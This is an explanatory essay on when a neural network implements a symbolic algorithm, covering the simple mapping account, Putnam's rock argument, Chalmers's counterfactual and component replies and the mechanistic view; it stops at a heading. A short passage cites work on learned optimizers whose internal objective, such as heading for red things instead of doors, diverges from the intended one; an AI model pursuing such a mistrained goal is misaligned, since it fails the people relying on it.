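# When a neural network implements a symbolic reasoner, and when it can only be described as one

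## What it means to say that a network contains a reasoner

A physical system implements an abstract computation when it carries that computation out. A laptop that sorts a list implements some sorting procedure, while most people would say that a rock implements none. The laptop is an easy case because engineers built it to run programs. Artificial neural networks are harder to judge because their behaviour comes from training on examples, and no one writes down the procedure that a trained network will follow. Researchers nevertheless report that particular networks contain reasoners, search procedures or models of the world. These are claims about implementation, so whether they are true depends partly on what it takes to implement a computation.

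*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives an influential definition of an optimizer as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective, and that explicitly represents that objective. By this definition, whether a system is an optimizer depends on "what algorithm it is physically implementing" and not on its input-output behaviour. In the paper's example, a bottle cap keeps water in the bottle but is not an optimizer, because it does not compare alternatives; its designer did the searching. A neural network would be an optimizer if it predicted the outcomes of several plans and chose the one with the best predicted outcome.

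Behaviour alone can't distinguish optimisers from other objects, because everything perfectly maximises an objective that scores 1 for whatever it in fact does and 0 for anything else. Hubinger and colleagues make this point about bricks and bottle caps. The phrase "physically implementing" in their definition therefore has to add a condition beyond behaviour, and the definition is only as clear as that condition.

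The word "search" is unclear too. *Searching for Search* (NicholasKees and janus, 2022) notes that an image classifier takes in a huge range of pictures and narrows each one, layer by layer, to a single label. This resembles homing in on a target, but it does not seem to be the kind of optimization that worries safety researchers. Most people count some textbook planning methods as search but disagree about whether natural selection qualifies. Even a perfect definition of search would not settle what it takes for a network to run a search.

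### Networks, functions and algorithms

A neural network turns its input into a list of numbers and passes the list through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers by stored weights, adds up the products and applies a simple non-linear rule, such as replacing negative results with zero. The list a layer produces for a given input is the network's hidden state at that layer. Training adjusts the weights over many examples until the network produces the right outputs.

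Anyone who has a network's weights can compute every hidden state exactly. In that sense, researchers already know all the low-level causal facts about the network, as Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) point out in *Causal Abstraction*. But a long list of multiplications does not help a person understand how the network solves its task. Researchers want a description at what the vision scientist David Marr called the algorithmic level, which lies between the low-level mechanics and the record of inputs and outputs.

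A function pairs each input with an output. An algorithm is a procedure with named intermediate steps that gets from the input to the output, and several algorithms can compute the same function. For example, selection sort and mergesort turn any list into the same sorted list, but selection sort's running time grows with the square of the list's length, while mergesort's grows much more slowly. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) treats a task as a function and an algorithm as one hypothesis about how to solve the task. It represents the algorithm as a graph whose inner nodes hold the intermediate values.

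A symbolic reasoner is a system that derives conclusions by applying general rules to structured, reusable representations. Given "if P then Q" and "P", it concludes Q, whatever P and Q are. Structure matters because rearranging the same parts can change the meaning. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, give the example of "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats". If a network encoded a sentence by giving each word a list of numbers and adding the lists, both sentences would get the same code, since addition ignores order. A symbolic representation avoids this by tying each word to a role, such as subject or object. McCoy and colleagues propose that ordinary networks, including large language models, do something equivalent in their hidden states, though no one designed them to.

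The claim that a network contains a reasoner goes further than the observation that its answers look reasoned. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes early language models that solved school mathematics problems while writing out steps much like a person's. But more than one internal procedure could produce such steps.

A world model here means internal states that represent the state of some domain and that the system uses to predict what happens in that domain or act in it. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, imagine a robot vacuum cleaner whose network receives camera images and sends commands to the motors. The network has a world model if, somewhere between camera and motors, its hidden state contains the robot's position on a floor plan and that information determines how the robot moves. Sometimes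 engineers build such a part into the system. *World Models* (2018) describes a network trained to produce a compressed, predictive representation of an environment and a small controller that learns to act using it, so the designers know where the world model is. The disputed cases are networks that were built without such a part but may have developed one.

Li and colleagues also explain why accuracy cannot settle those cases. A program could predict every board position in tic-tac-toe perfectly by looking up the sequence of moves in a stored table, but calling the table a model of the game would be unhelpful.

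### One task, several algorithms

The running example is a small task whose input is four objects in two pairs. The output is yes if the objects within each pair are the same, or if they are different in both pairs, and no otherwise. Two triangles followed by two squares get a yes, as do a triangle and a square followed by a circle and a star. Two triangles followed by a circle and a star get a no. In symbols, the output is the truth value of (x1 = x2) = (x3 = x4).

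Psychologists have used versions of this task since the 1980s to test abstract thought, because it involves a relation between relations. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) recount in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* that humans and chimpanzees succeed at it, and that some researchers have argued that success requires a symbolic architecture. The obvious algorithm, here called the adjacent-pairs algorithm, has two intermediate steps, comparing x1 with x2 and comparing x3 with x4, and then checks whether the two results agree.

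An alternate-pairs algorithm compares x1 with x3 and x2 with x4, then checks whether those results agree. Its intermediate steps differ from the original algorithm's, but when the objects can only be 0 or 1, it gives the same output on all 16 possible inputs. Both algorithms then output yes exactly when the number of 1s is even, because changing any one object flips one of the two comparisons, and so flips the answer, however the objects are paired. A table with one row for each input computes the same function without any comparisons.

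With more than two kinds of object the two pairings separate.

| Input | Adjacent pairs | Alternate pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | same, same: yes | different, different: yes |
| 1, 0, 1, 0 | different, different: yes | same, same: yes |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | different, same: no | different, same: no |
| A, B, A, C | different, different: yes | same, different: no |

Three shapes allow 81 inputs, and the two algorithms disagree on 24 of them. The 16-row table has no entry for a third shape. Someone could extend it to 81 rows, but a table for 100 shapes would need 100 million, while the text of the adjacent-pairs algorithm would stay the same length. (Lookup tables have a long history in this debate; the philosopher Ned Block used a gigantic one to argue that a machine could converse sensibly without any intelligence.)

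A network for the task can be very small, such as the hand-wired one with thirteen units that Geiger, Harding and Icard describe, which simplifies a design from *Causal Abstraction*. Four units hold the inputs. The four units in the next layer compute x1 − x2, x2 − x1, x3 − x4 and x4 − x3, with negative results replaced by zero. If x1 and x2 are equal, both units for that pair hold zero; otherwise, one holds a positive number. If d1 and d2 are the sizes of the differences in the first and second pairs, the remaining layers compute |d1 − d2| − 0.99·d1 − 0.99·d2, up to the choice of a small constant. A positive result means no, and anything else means yes. The input 1, 0, 1, 1 gives 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, so the answer is no. The input 1, 0, 0, 1 gives −1.98, so the answer is yes.

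Here the adjacent-pairs algorithm seems clearly present, because someone put it there. Training doesn't produce anything as easy to read. In *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) trained a simple network on the task until it made no errors, then asked whether it computes the two equalities as intermediate values. They concluded from experiments on its hidden states that it "truly implements a symbolic, tree-structured algorithm". This is a stronger claim than that the algorithm fits the outputs, which the network's perfect score had already shown.

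### What depends on the answer

One practical reason to care which algorithm a network implements is that knowing it helps predict what the network will do on new inputs. Suppose someone has tested a network only on 0s and 1s and wants to know what it will do with A, B, A, C. They can't work this out from the test results, which fit both pairings equally well, but they can if they know the algorithm. The adjacent-pairs algorithm gives a yes for A, B, A, C. Numbering the shapes 0, 1 and 2 turns this input into 0, 1, 0, 2, for which the hand-wired network gives 1 − 0.99 − 1.98 = −1.97, which is also a yes. Other implementation claims are useful in the same way. Curtis-Trudel (2024) observes in *Computation in Context* that if a robot implements a certain pathfinding algorithm, one should be able to predict its route through an obstacle course.

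Knowing the algorithm narrows the possible outcomes for a new input but doesn't guarantee one, because the input must also reach the algorithm in a suitable form. A network could compare pairs correctly for every shape in its training data and still fail on arrows if its earlier layers don't turn arrows into values that the comparison can use.

The same distinction matters to safety researchers studying goals. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent trained to reach the door in a series of mazes where every door happens to be red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn identical scores throughout training, but in a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, the two objectives lead to different places. If the agent is an optimizer, it contains an objective that researchers might find before anyone runs that maze. If it is a collection of learned reflexes, it may contain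 no objective, even though an observer can describe its behaviour as pursuing one. The distinction also applies to plans. A chess program that has memorised openings and one that looks ahead can play the same first ten moves, but only the second has candidate continuations in its internal states for a researcher to read.

The link between search and goals is a conjecture. Hubinger and colleagues assume that a system that searches will pursue a coherent goal, but they acknowledge that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for this.

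### The simple mapping account

What, then, does a network have to do to implement the adjacent-pairs algorithm and not merely match its outputs? The most straightforward answer goes back to work that Hilary Putnam published in the 1960s, and Peter Godfrey-Smith later named it the simple mapping account. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* sets it out, a physical system S performs a computation C if and only if two conditions hold:

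1. There is a mapping *f* from states of S, or from groups of such states, to states of C.
2. Whenever C has a transition from state m1 to state m2, and S is in a state that *f* pairs with m1, S goes into a state that *f* pairs with m2.

The hand-wired network meets both conditions. The mapping pairs a hidden state with "first pair same" when the two units for that pair hold equal values, and with "first pair different" otherwise. It treats the second pair the same way. On the input 1, 0, 0, 1, the four units hold 1, 0, 0, 1, which the mapping pairs with "different, different". From there the algorithm moves to yes and the network to −1.98, which the mapping pairs with yes. The network and the algorithm match in this way on all 16 inputs.

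The account is attractive because it explains implementation through a structure-preserving map, which mathematicians understand well. Curtis-Trudel notes that it suits a wide range of computational models. It places no condition on what the system is made of, so silicon and nerve cells can run the same algorithm. It also appears to supply what the phrase "physically implementing" was meant to add, because the mapping has to cover the intermediate steps as well as the outputs. A system with no states to pair with "first pair same" would not count as implementing the algorithm, even if its answers were good.

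The account also fits the way engineers work. *What does it mean for a system to compute?* (2025) points out that a computer's designers decide in advance which physical states stand for which inputs and outputs. Naturally occurring systems come with no such mapping, and the choice of mapping can change which computation we take them to perform. A trained network falls somewhere between the two, because its builders fix what the inputs and outputs stand for, but researchers have to work out afterwards what the hidden states stand for.

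The simple mapping account sets no limit on which mappings count. Mappings are so easy to find that Putnam himself later argued that every ordinary object implements every computation in a broad class.

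## The argument that every object implements every computation, and the causal replies

Putnam made the argument in an appendix to his 1988 book *Representation and Reality*. It concerns finite-state automata, which are abstract machines with a fixed number of states and a table of rules for moving between them. Putnam started with automata that have no inputs or outputs, so the table gives exactly one next state for each state. He claimed to prove that every ordinary open system implements every such automaton. An open system is any object that its surroundings can affect, such as a rock, which is affected by light and gravity.

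Putnam was arguing against functionalism, the view that having a mind is a matter of having the right functional organisation. If implementing the right automaton were enough for a mind, and a rock implemented every automaton, then the rock would have a mind. His construction uses no facts about minds, so if it works, it also undermines the claim that a particular network implements the adjacent-pairs algorithm, at least for anyone who holds the simple mapping account.

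### A rock that runs A, B, A, B

Take an automaton with two states, A and B, in which B always follows A and A always follows B. Over four steps it runs A, B, A, B. Sprevak (2012), in *Three Challenges to Chalmers on Computational Implementation*, shows how to find this run in a rock:

1. Choose a stretch of time, say four minutes, and divide it into four equal intervals.
2. Collect all the exact physical states that the rock passes through in the first interval and call the collection r1. Do the same for the other intervals to get r2, r3 and r4.
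3. Let A be the state of being in r1 or r3, and let B be the state of being in r2 or r4.

The rock goes from r1 to r2, which the mapping pairs with a move from A to B. It then goes from r2 to r3 (B to A) and from r3 to r4 (A to B). Every transition matches the automaton's table, so both conditions of the simple mapping account hold.

The construction works only if the four collections don't overlap, because a physical state in both r1 and r2 would count as A and B at once. Putnam therefore assumed that an ordinary object is never in exactly the same total state twice, since radiation from natural clocks keeps changing it. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, accepts this assumption. He notes that some objects might repeat a state if outside influences cancelled out, but the result would still be striking if it held only for objects that never repeat one.

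The same rock history fits any other automaton without inputs if the mapping is changed. For an automaton that runs A, B, C, B, state A is r1, B is r2 or r4, and C is r3. The argument can be made with other objects too, and *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) gives the example of the changing shape of a falling leaf's shadow.

Many readers feel that "r1 or r3" is not a real physical state. Sprevak replies that science and engineering routinely use such either-or states. A given amount of thermal energy can come from a huge number of different arrangements of molecules, and a computer may store the same value as signals in different places. Another objection is that Putnam's states change with time. Chalmers thinks this misreads the argument, because the times only pick out the collections. After that, whether the rock is in r1 depends on its physical condition, not on the time.

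### A pail of water and a wall

Two less formal arguments reach similar conclusions. The philosopher Ian Hinckfuss imagined a pail of water in the sun. So much happens in it at the microscopic level that, for a short time, some of the activity might match the organisation of a human mind. John Searle made a stronger claim about the wall behind his desk. A typical wall contains more than 10^25 atoms, and Searle thought some pattern in their movements must have the same structure as the WordStar word-processing program.

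Hinckfuss's argument requires only that a coincidence be possible in one object for a moment. *A Behavioural Foundation for Natural Computing and a Programmability Test* (2013) gives the wording of both Searle's and Putnam's claims. Searle's covers any program, but only objects that are "sufficiently complex". Putnam's covers every ordinary open system, for any number of steps and any stretch of time, but only automata without inputs or outputs, so neither claim includes the other. Putnam's is better supported because he constructs the mapping, while Searle relies on the number of atoms to make it likely that one exists. As Sprevak points out, a sceptic can reasonably ask Searle to produce the mapping.

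Williams (2023), in *Implementation and Interpretation*, separates two worries that tend to get confused in discussions of these cases. The first is that the conditions for implementing a computation become so trivial that everything meets them, and the second is that the conditions for saying which computation a system performs become trivial. The dispute about neural networks mostly concerns the second. Nobody doubts that a network running on a computer computes something, but the adjacent-pairs and alternate-pairs algorithms can't both explain its answers if every record of its states fits both.

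### What the rock would have done

The usual reply to Putnam is that the rock merely happened to go through the right states. To implement an automaton, an object must also meet the counterfactual condition, which requires that it *would* have followed the automaton's table from states and inputs that did not occur. An adding machine, for example, must correctly answer the sums people type in, and it must also be true that it would have correctly answered other sums if they had typed those in.

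Chalmers argues that the rock fails this condition in two ways. First, its actual transitions are unreliable. Sprevak points out that if one extra photon had hit the rock, or if the Sun had been a centimetre further away, the rock might have gone from r1 into some state outside r2. Putnam's construction gives no reason to think otherwise. Putnam argued that being in A determined the rock's move to B, but he assumed that the outside influences during the next interval were already known. Chalmers considers this illegitimate, because fixing everything that acts on the rock during the next minute comes close to fixing its state for that minute, whatever state it was in before.

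The rock also lacks the automaton's transitions that did not occur during its run. Suppose the automaton has two more states, C and D, which follow each other just as A and B do. The rock's four minutes contain nothing to pair with C or D. Someone could pair C with a physical state that the rock never entered, but there is no reason to expect that the rock would go from there to D. The rock would have gone to D whenever it was in C only in the sense that it was never in C.

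The rock reproduces a trace, which is the sequence of states an automaton passes through on a single run. Many automata can produce the same trace. Chalmers compares the rock to a videotape of a person's life, which could go through the same sequence of events as the person without being able to respond to anything.

Putnam had anticipated an objection about counterfactuals and replied that they are too vague to rely on. On David Lewis's theory, a counterfactual is true if its consequence holds in the possible worlds most similar to ours, and Putnam thought that "similar" was less clear than the notion it was supposed to explain. Chalmers answers that implementation requires a lawful connection, not a measure of similarity. In all or nearly all circumstances where the object is in state A, however it got there, it must go to state B. Laws of nature must also hold across circumstances. If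 two bodies attracted each other only between 12:00 and 12:07 today, because of unusual conditions, we would not call that a law.

### A clock and a dial

Many philosophers once believed that the counterfactual condition defeated the triviality arguments outright. Chalmers had said so himself, but in his 1996 paper he showed that a rock with a simple addition meets the condition.

The addition has two parts. A clock is a component that reliably goes through a series of states 1, 2, 3 and so on, whatever happens around it. A dial is a component with several settings that stays wherever someone puts it. For the four-state automaton just described, in which A and B alternate and C and D alternate, the mapping is:

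| | Clock odd | Clock even |
|---|---|---|
| Dial at 1 | A | B |
| Dial at 2 | C | D |

Suppose the dial is at 1. The object reliably runs A, B, A, B because the clock is reliable. If the dial had been at 2, the object would have run C, D, C, D. Every transition in the table, including those that never occur, therefore has a counterpart that would occur if the object were in the relevant state. An automaton with more separate sequences needs a dial with more settings.

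Chalmers concludes that every object with a clock and a dial implements every automaton without inputs. He supposes that the clock never stops, because otherwise nothing would follow its last state. Most objects already contain suitable parts, and Sprevak notes that putting a wristwatch inside one that doesn't would be enough.

The counterfactual condition still excludes almost everything when an object has no spare states. For example, a device might have ten states and a fixed rule for which state follows which. There are 10^10 possible tables for a ten-state automaton, because any of the ten states can follow each state. A mapping from the device to such an automaton has to pair their states one to one, and there are only 10!, or 3,628,800, ways to do that. The device therefore implements at most about one in 2,755 of the possible tables. With twenty states the share falls to at most one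 in 43 million, and it keeps shrinking towards zero as states are added.

The few remaining tables differ only in how they name the states. The device can also implement smaller automata if someone groups its states, so the count does not limit it to exactly one computation. The count does not constrain the clock and dial in the same way, because they provide many more physical states than the automaton needs. How many computations the counterfactual condition rules out therefore depends on how many distinct physical states are available for the mapping.

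Chalmers instead concludes that automata without inputs are the wrong tool for describing a mind, because they have almost no structure for a physical system to match. Each one consists of a few sequences of states that end in cycles, and no state has more than one successor. This is why computer scientists rarely use them.

### Adding inputs and outputs

Inputs allow an automaton to branch, because the same state can lead to different successors depending on the input. Putnam accepted that his universal result doesn't extend to automata with inputs and outputs, because a rock doesn't take keystrokes or print answers. He argued instead that any object with the right input-output behaviour implements every automaton with that behaviour. Functionalism would then reduce to behaviourism, the view that mental states are only dispositions to behave.

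Chalmers illustrates how odd this would be with two machines. One outputs zero whatever number it receives. The other does a long calculation to determine whether the number is prime, then outputs zero either way. The two behave the same way, but it is hard to believe that a device built to be the first is also the second.

Putnam's construction fails here too, because it matches only the inputs the object actually received. Chalmers again repairs it, this time by adding an input memory, a component that goes into a different state for every possible sequence of inputs, as a tape recorder would. He proves that any object with an input memory and a dial implements every automaton with the same input-output behaviour as the object.

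For example, a device could do the same-or-different task by reading four objects, each 0 or 1, storing them in order and looking up the answer in the 16-row table. After it reads 1, 0, 1, 0, its memory holds that list. We can find the adjacent-pairs algorithm in the device by mapping this memory state to "different, different", or the alternate-pairs algorithm by mapping it to "same, same", and we can label the other 15 lists in the same way. The device never compares anything, but both mappings pass the counterfactual test, because a different input would have made the device store a different list, which each mapping also labels correctly.

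Chalmers doubts that requiring the memory to affect the output would solve the problem, though he leaves the possibility open. His reason is that the calculation in a genuine prime-testing machine that always prints zero doesn't affect its output either. He also mentions a standard theorem that any two finite-state automata with the same input-output behaviour implement a common, simpler automaton. If a system's mental properties depend only on the simplest automaton that accounts for its behaviour, any two systems that behave alike have the same mental properties. A finite-state description is therefore a poor way to distinguish algorithms that compute the same function.

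As Sprevak notes, Peter Godfrey-Smith showed in 2009 that a similar triviality arises under even weaker assumptions than an input memory and a dial. Godfrey-Smith proposed restricting the mapping to groups of physical states that belong together naturally, which excludes gerrymandered groups like "r1 or r3". This would block all the constructions so far, because the physical states they map to a single computational state may have nothing in common except that the construction requires them to share a label.

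It is hard to say which groups of states are natural. Chalmers doubts that any objective distinction between natural and unnatural states can settle this, and some genuine implementations use either-or states. In the hand-wired network for the same-or-different task, "first pair different" covers two situations, because either of the pair's two units may be the positive one. Grouping them seems acceptable because both affect the next layer in the same way. But then the states' causal role, rather than their physical similarity, justifies the grouping.

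### States made of separate parts

Chalmers's own solution is to replace the finite-state automaton, in which each state is a single label with no internal structure, with what he calls a combinatorial-state automaton. Here a state is a list of components, each of which can take several values, like the squares on a Turing machine's tape. The automaton's table specifies how each component's next value depends on the current values of the components and on the input.

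An object implements such an automaton if its internal state can be divided into parts that correspond to the automaton's components, with each part in its own region of the object. Given any combination of component values and inputs, the object would also have to go into the right next combination and produce the right output. The relations between the parts therefore have to match those between the components, even for combinations that never occur.

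The hand-wired network passes this test for the adjacent-pairs algorithm. Someone could set the units for the first pair to "different", and the later layers would then answer no if the units for the second pair were set to "same" and yes if they were set to "different". The device with a memory and a table has no separate parts that play these roles.

Requiring a separate physical region for each component makes a false mapping much harder to construct. An automaton with three components, each of which is 0 or 1, has eight overall states. If those states were single labels, someone looking for a mapping could choose a group of physical states for each one independently. With three separate regions, they can choose only what counts as 0 and what counts as 1 in each region, which gives them six choices. Those choices fix all eight combinations, and each combination must lead to the right next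 value in all three regions, which makes 24 requirements. With twenty components, there are 40 choices and almost 21 million requirements.

In one Putnam-style imitation that Chalmers found, every region stores a complete record of what all the regions held at the previous step, along with the input. Each region's state then identifies the whole preceding state, so a mapping can give it whatever label the table requires. But with three regions, the records triple in length at every step, and after 100 steps they are 3^100, or about 5 × 10^47, times longer than at the start. The object would soon be larger than the known universe. Chalmers argues that any such imitation would grow in this way, so none could actually exist.

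He is still not satisfied, because an object of that size would count as an implementation if it existed, and he thinks it shouldn't. He suggests requiring a uniform causal mechanism behind each transition, instead of the patchwork that the giant records provide, but he leaves it to others to define "uniform".

### Objections to the component account

Brown (2012), in *Combinatorial-State Automata and Models of Computation*, suggests that finite combinatorial-state automata without inputs still have trivial implementations, very similar to the ones Chalmers introduced components to avoid. Chalmers had claimed the opposite. He wanted the component structure alone to be enough, so that the account would cover a person who is completely paralysed and can't see or hear. The disagreement matters less for neural networks, which nearly always have inputs.

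Brown's other criticisms bear more directly on networks. He argues that combinatorial-state automata don't represent algorithms clearly, because they can perform any computation in a single step. The table may let a component depend on all the others at once, in any way. In the same-or-different task, an automaton could go straight from the four objects to the answer without representing either comparison. So we can learn about an algorithm by matching an object to such an automaton only if the automaton has the same components and steps as the algorithm. Brown adds that without further restrictions these automata could even "compute" functions that no Turing machine can.

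Sprevak's first objection is related, and concerns Chalmers's claim that his account covers every computational model because any other model can be translated into a combinatorial-state automaton. Sprevak accepts that a translation can preserve what a machine computes, but denies that it preserves how the machine computes it. A Turing machine has a head, which controls the process, and a tape, which holds the data. The translation turns both into entries in one long list. A Turing machine also has to pass over every square between square 1 and square 15,000 to get from one to the other, whereas a component of the automaton can depend directly on any other component. Someone could add labels and extra steps to restore these features, but Sprevak thinks this amounts to rebuilding the Turing machine inside the automaton, and would have to be repeated for every new type of computer.

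His second objection is that if implementation consists in a mapping between physical and abstract states, we have to say whether the mapping exists independently of anyone's mind and whether it requires abstract objects to exist. These questions arise wherever people apply mathematics to the world, for example in measurement. Sprevak doesn't think this makes them less serious, but they give us no more reason to doubt claims about implementation than claims about length or temperature.

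The third objection is the most damaging. Components help only if they correspond to independent parts of the object. Chalmers recognizes that if the definition of each component could draw on the state of the whole object, anything that implemented the corresponding finite-state automaton would also implement the component version, so he requires separate regions. Sprevak argues that separate regions are neither necessary nor sufficient.

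Separate locations are not necessary, because real devices store different values in the same place. Radio signals at different frequencies can occupy the same space, and early computers stored data as pulses travelling through one tube of mercury. Modern computers also move values around in memory while a program runs. Requiring separate locations would also be awkward for trained networks, which may spread a single value over many units.

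Sprevak argues that separate regions are not sufficient by dividing an ordinary object into neighbouring regions and applying Putnam's construction to each. A suitable mapping treats whatever happens at the borders between regions as their inputs and outputs, so the object as a whole implements the component automaton. Sprevak says that it is not hard to extend this from a single run to all the transitions that would have occurred, but he doesn't carry out that step, which is the difficult one. In a real component automaton, changing one part has to change what the other parts do next. Chalmers's argument about size suggests that regions chosen without regard to their causal relations could meet this requirement only by storing everything. The case that "separate region" is the wrong definition of an independent part is therefore stronger than the case that this construction succeeds.

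Sprevak regards independent parts as the most important element of the account and asks for a better definition of them. Mallah's *Structure and Dynamics in Implementation of Computations* suggests using measures of information, not location, to test whether parts of a state are independent. Sprevak would prefer to look at what the parts represent.

### Whether unrealised possibilities should matter

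All these accounts assume that what an object would have done can affect what it is computing now. Bishop (2002) argues in *Counterfactuals cannot count* that this is a mistake, at least for conscious experience.

Bishop imagines a robot that looks at a red square and reports its colour. Suppose the robot's program gives it an experience of red. Because the input never changes, the program takes a single path through its branches, and an engineer can delete the others one by one. The robot then goes through a fixed sequence of states, which a simple counter could match under Putnam's mapping. Bishop finds it implausible that the robot would lose its experience at some point during the deletions, as it would have to if the counterfactual condition were right about experience, when they removed only branches it wasn't using.

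According to Bishop, Chalmers objects that the final robot is no longer sensitive to its input. Bishop responds with a robot that still has its full program but whose camera has broken, so that its image store permanently contains a red square. This robot is insensitive to what is in front of it too, and Bishop thinks it clear that losing this sensitivity can't by itself affect what it experiences. (Mallah rejects arguments that replace a system step by step, and answers them with a thought experiment about partial brains.)

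Bishop's argument seriously challenges the view that experience at a given moment depends on which automaton a system implements. It is much weaker against the counterfactual condition as an account of implementation. Bishop claims only that every open system implements the *trace* of a program on a given input, which Chalmers can accept. The deletions also change what the device can do. The original robot would have reported a blue square correctly, while the clockwork one would have called it red. Similarly, removing units that are inactive on every test input would leave a network's test answers unchanged, but the network might then fail on a new input.

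### Several computations at once

The counterfactual condition and the component structure were meant to stop an object from implementing every computation, but they don't guarantee that it implements only one. Shagrir (2012), in *Computation, implementation, cognition*, argues that the theories that block Putnam's conclusion are still compatible with the weaker conclusion that the laws of nature allow a single system to implement several complex automata at once.

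Suppose an electronic gate's output voltage is high only when both of its input voltages are high. If high stands for 1 and low for 0, the gate computes AND. If high stands for 0 and low for 1, the output is 0 only when both inputs are 0, so the same gate computes OR. We cannot use counterfactuals to choose between these descriptions, because both are correct for every possible input. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* uses a similar example, in which the function computed depends on how the next system uses the output.

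In *The Multiple-Computations Theorem and the Physics of Singling Out a Computation*, Hemmo and Shenker derive a restricted version of Putnam's result from statistical mechanics. They argue that a system's interaction with its environment can't by itself single out one of the computations the system implements.

How serious this is depends on what a theory of implementation is meant to do. Chalmers accepts that every object implements an automaton with one state and that a computer can run several programs at once, because it remains an objective matter whether any given description is true of a system. He would worry only if every system implemented every complex automaton. Shagrir (2022), in *The Nature of Physical Computation*, is also willing to accept that every physical system could perform *some* computation under certain circumstances. The gate partly supports this view, since anyone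 who knows which voltage stands for 1 will predict the same voltages from either description. But a researcher who wants to say that the gate computes AND and not OR needs a further condition, such as one about what the voltages represent or what the gate is for.

### Recorded activations

Researchers often start studying a network by running it on a fixed set of inputs and saving the hidden states. These saved states alone can't show which computation the network implements because, like the rock's states, they can be mapped onto the steps of many different computations.

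Suppose a researcher trains a network on the same-or-different task, runs it on the 16 inputs made of 0s and 1s, and records the hidden state at one layer for each input. Each hidden state is a list of finely graded numbers, so all 16 could easily be different. If they are, the researcher can define "x1 and x3 are the same" to mean that the hidden state is one of the eight produced by inputs where x1 = x3, and can define "x2 and x4 are the same" similarly. Under this mapping, the record fits the alternate-pairs algorithm perfectly. With different definitions, the same record fits the adjacent-pairs algorithm. These are Putnam's either-or states, with inputs in place of minutes. The same method would work for a record of a million inputs, as long as no hidden state occurred twice.

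Putnam assumed that the rock is never in the same state twice, but a network's hidden states can repeat, and this can block the mapping. The hand-wired network's comparison units are all zero for both 0, 0, 0, 0 and 0, 0, 1, 1. The alternate-pairs algorithm requires "same, same" for the first input and "different, different" for the second, and no mapping can pair one hidden state with both. So even on the simple mapping account, this layer doesn't hold the algorithm's intermediate steps.

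When the hidden states don't repeat, the record isn't enough to determine which algorithm the network follows, because it doesn't show how the network would respond to a third shape, or what answer it would give if someone changed only one part of the hidden state. Unlike a rock's history, however, a network's computation is easy to rerun. Anyone with the weights can give the network A, B, A, C, or replace some of the numbers in a hidden state and compute the remaining layers.

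Such experiments test the counterfactual claims directly, but they don't settle which mappings to allow. Geiger and colleagues point out that philosophers have presumed causal and counterfactual constraints would be enough to avoid triviality. Chalmers tried to limit the mappings by requiring separate regions, and a theorem Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 shows what can happen in networks when the mappings are unrestricted.

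## Requirements on mechanism, purpose, content and simplicity

If implementing a computation only meant having the right causal structure, it would be hard to explain how a computer could make a mistake. Suppose a calculator with a faulty chip shows 5 for 2 + 2. Its causal structure no longer matches addition but matches some other function that gives 5 for those inputs, so on a causal account like Chalmers's, it has correctly computed that function. Most people would say it has added wrongly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this kind of error a miscomputation, and suggests that explaining it may be an advantage of the mechanistic account, which Gualtiero Piccinini developed in *Physical Computation* (2015).

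### Parts that have functions

On the mechanistic account, a computing system is a set of organised components that each have a function and together produce what the system can do. "Function" here means a purpose, such as the heart's purpose of pumping blood, not a pairing of inputs with outputs. The system computes if its function is to manipulate vehicles according to a rule. A vehicle is whatever carries the values, such as a voltage. The rule depends on differences between vehicles rather than on what they are made of, so different materials can run the same computation. A rock doesn't compute because its parts aren't organised to perform any function. A stomach's parts are, but it doesn't compute either, because digestion depends on the chemistry of the food.

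The hand-wired network for the same-or-different task shows what knowing a network's purpose adds. Suppose someone numbers 201 shapes from 0 to 200 and gives the network the pairs (0, 1) and (0, 200). The shapes in each pair are different, so the answer should be yes. But the network computes |1 − 200| − 0.99 − 198 = 0.01, and a positive result means no. The same thing happens whenever the shapes in both pairs differ and one difference is more than 199 times the other. If we know only the network's causal structure, we can say that it computes a function slightly different from the intended one. If we also know that its designers built it to compare pairs, we can say that it got the answer wrong. The fault here is in the design, whereas a comparison unit stuck at zero would be a malfunction.

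It is less clear what gives a trained network's parts their functions. According to Shagrir, Piccinini thinks a laptop's function depends on the goals of its designers or users. This account works well for a network's outputs but less well for its hidden states, because the people who train a network usually know which outputs they want and would often accept any algorithm that produced them.

These functions could instead come from training. Many philosophers of biology say that the heart's function is whatever past hearts did that led natural selection to preserve them. By analogy, a hidden unit's function would be whatever it did that led training to preserve its weights. If a unit became active when x1 and x2 differed, and training preserved its weights because this reduced errors, its function would be to detect that difference.

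But training can leave a function undecided. Suppose a network has seen only 0s and 1s in training and outputs no for A, B, A, C. It may have compared the adjacent pairs wrongly or the alternate pairs correctly. Both algorithms would have earned the same score throughout training. If the designers wanted it to compare adjacent pairs, the output disappointed them, but that doesn't show that a part malfunctioned. We could study how training changed the weights, but we would already need some idea of the algorithm to say which intermediate value a weight helped to compute.

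It can also be hard to say which parts of a network count as components, because a network may spread one value over hundreds of units. On the mechanistic account, a component doesn't have to be a single unit, but a researcher who proposes a pattern across many units would have to show that the pattern has its own role in producing the output.

A common objection to basing functions on history is that history makes no difference to what a system does now. If someone filled a network with random numbers and happened to get exactly the weights of a trained network, the two networks would respond identically to every input and every experiment, yet only the trained one would have parts with functions from training. A mechanist can reply that the accidental network gains functions once people start using it, and that before then there is no standard it could fail to meet. This is a reasonable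 account of error, but it also means that functions don't help predict what either network will do with A, B, A, C.

In *Triviality Arguments Reconsidered*, Schweizer (2019) makes the more general criticism that mechanists wrongly build features that a good explanation needs into the definition of computing. He also doubts that facts about "proper function" are objective. Dimitri Coelho Mollo answers this doubt by distinguishing designers and users from observers. A laptop's function depends on what its designers and users want, but an outside observer can't change it by describing the laptop differently.

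### Matching the information

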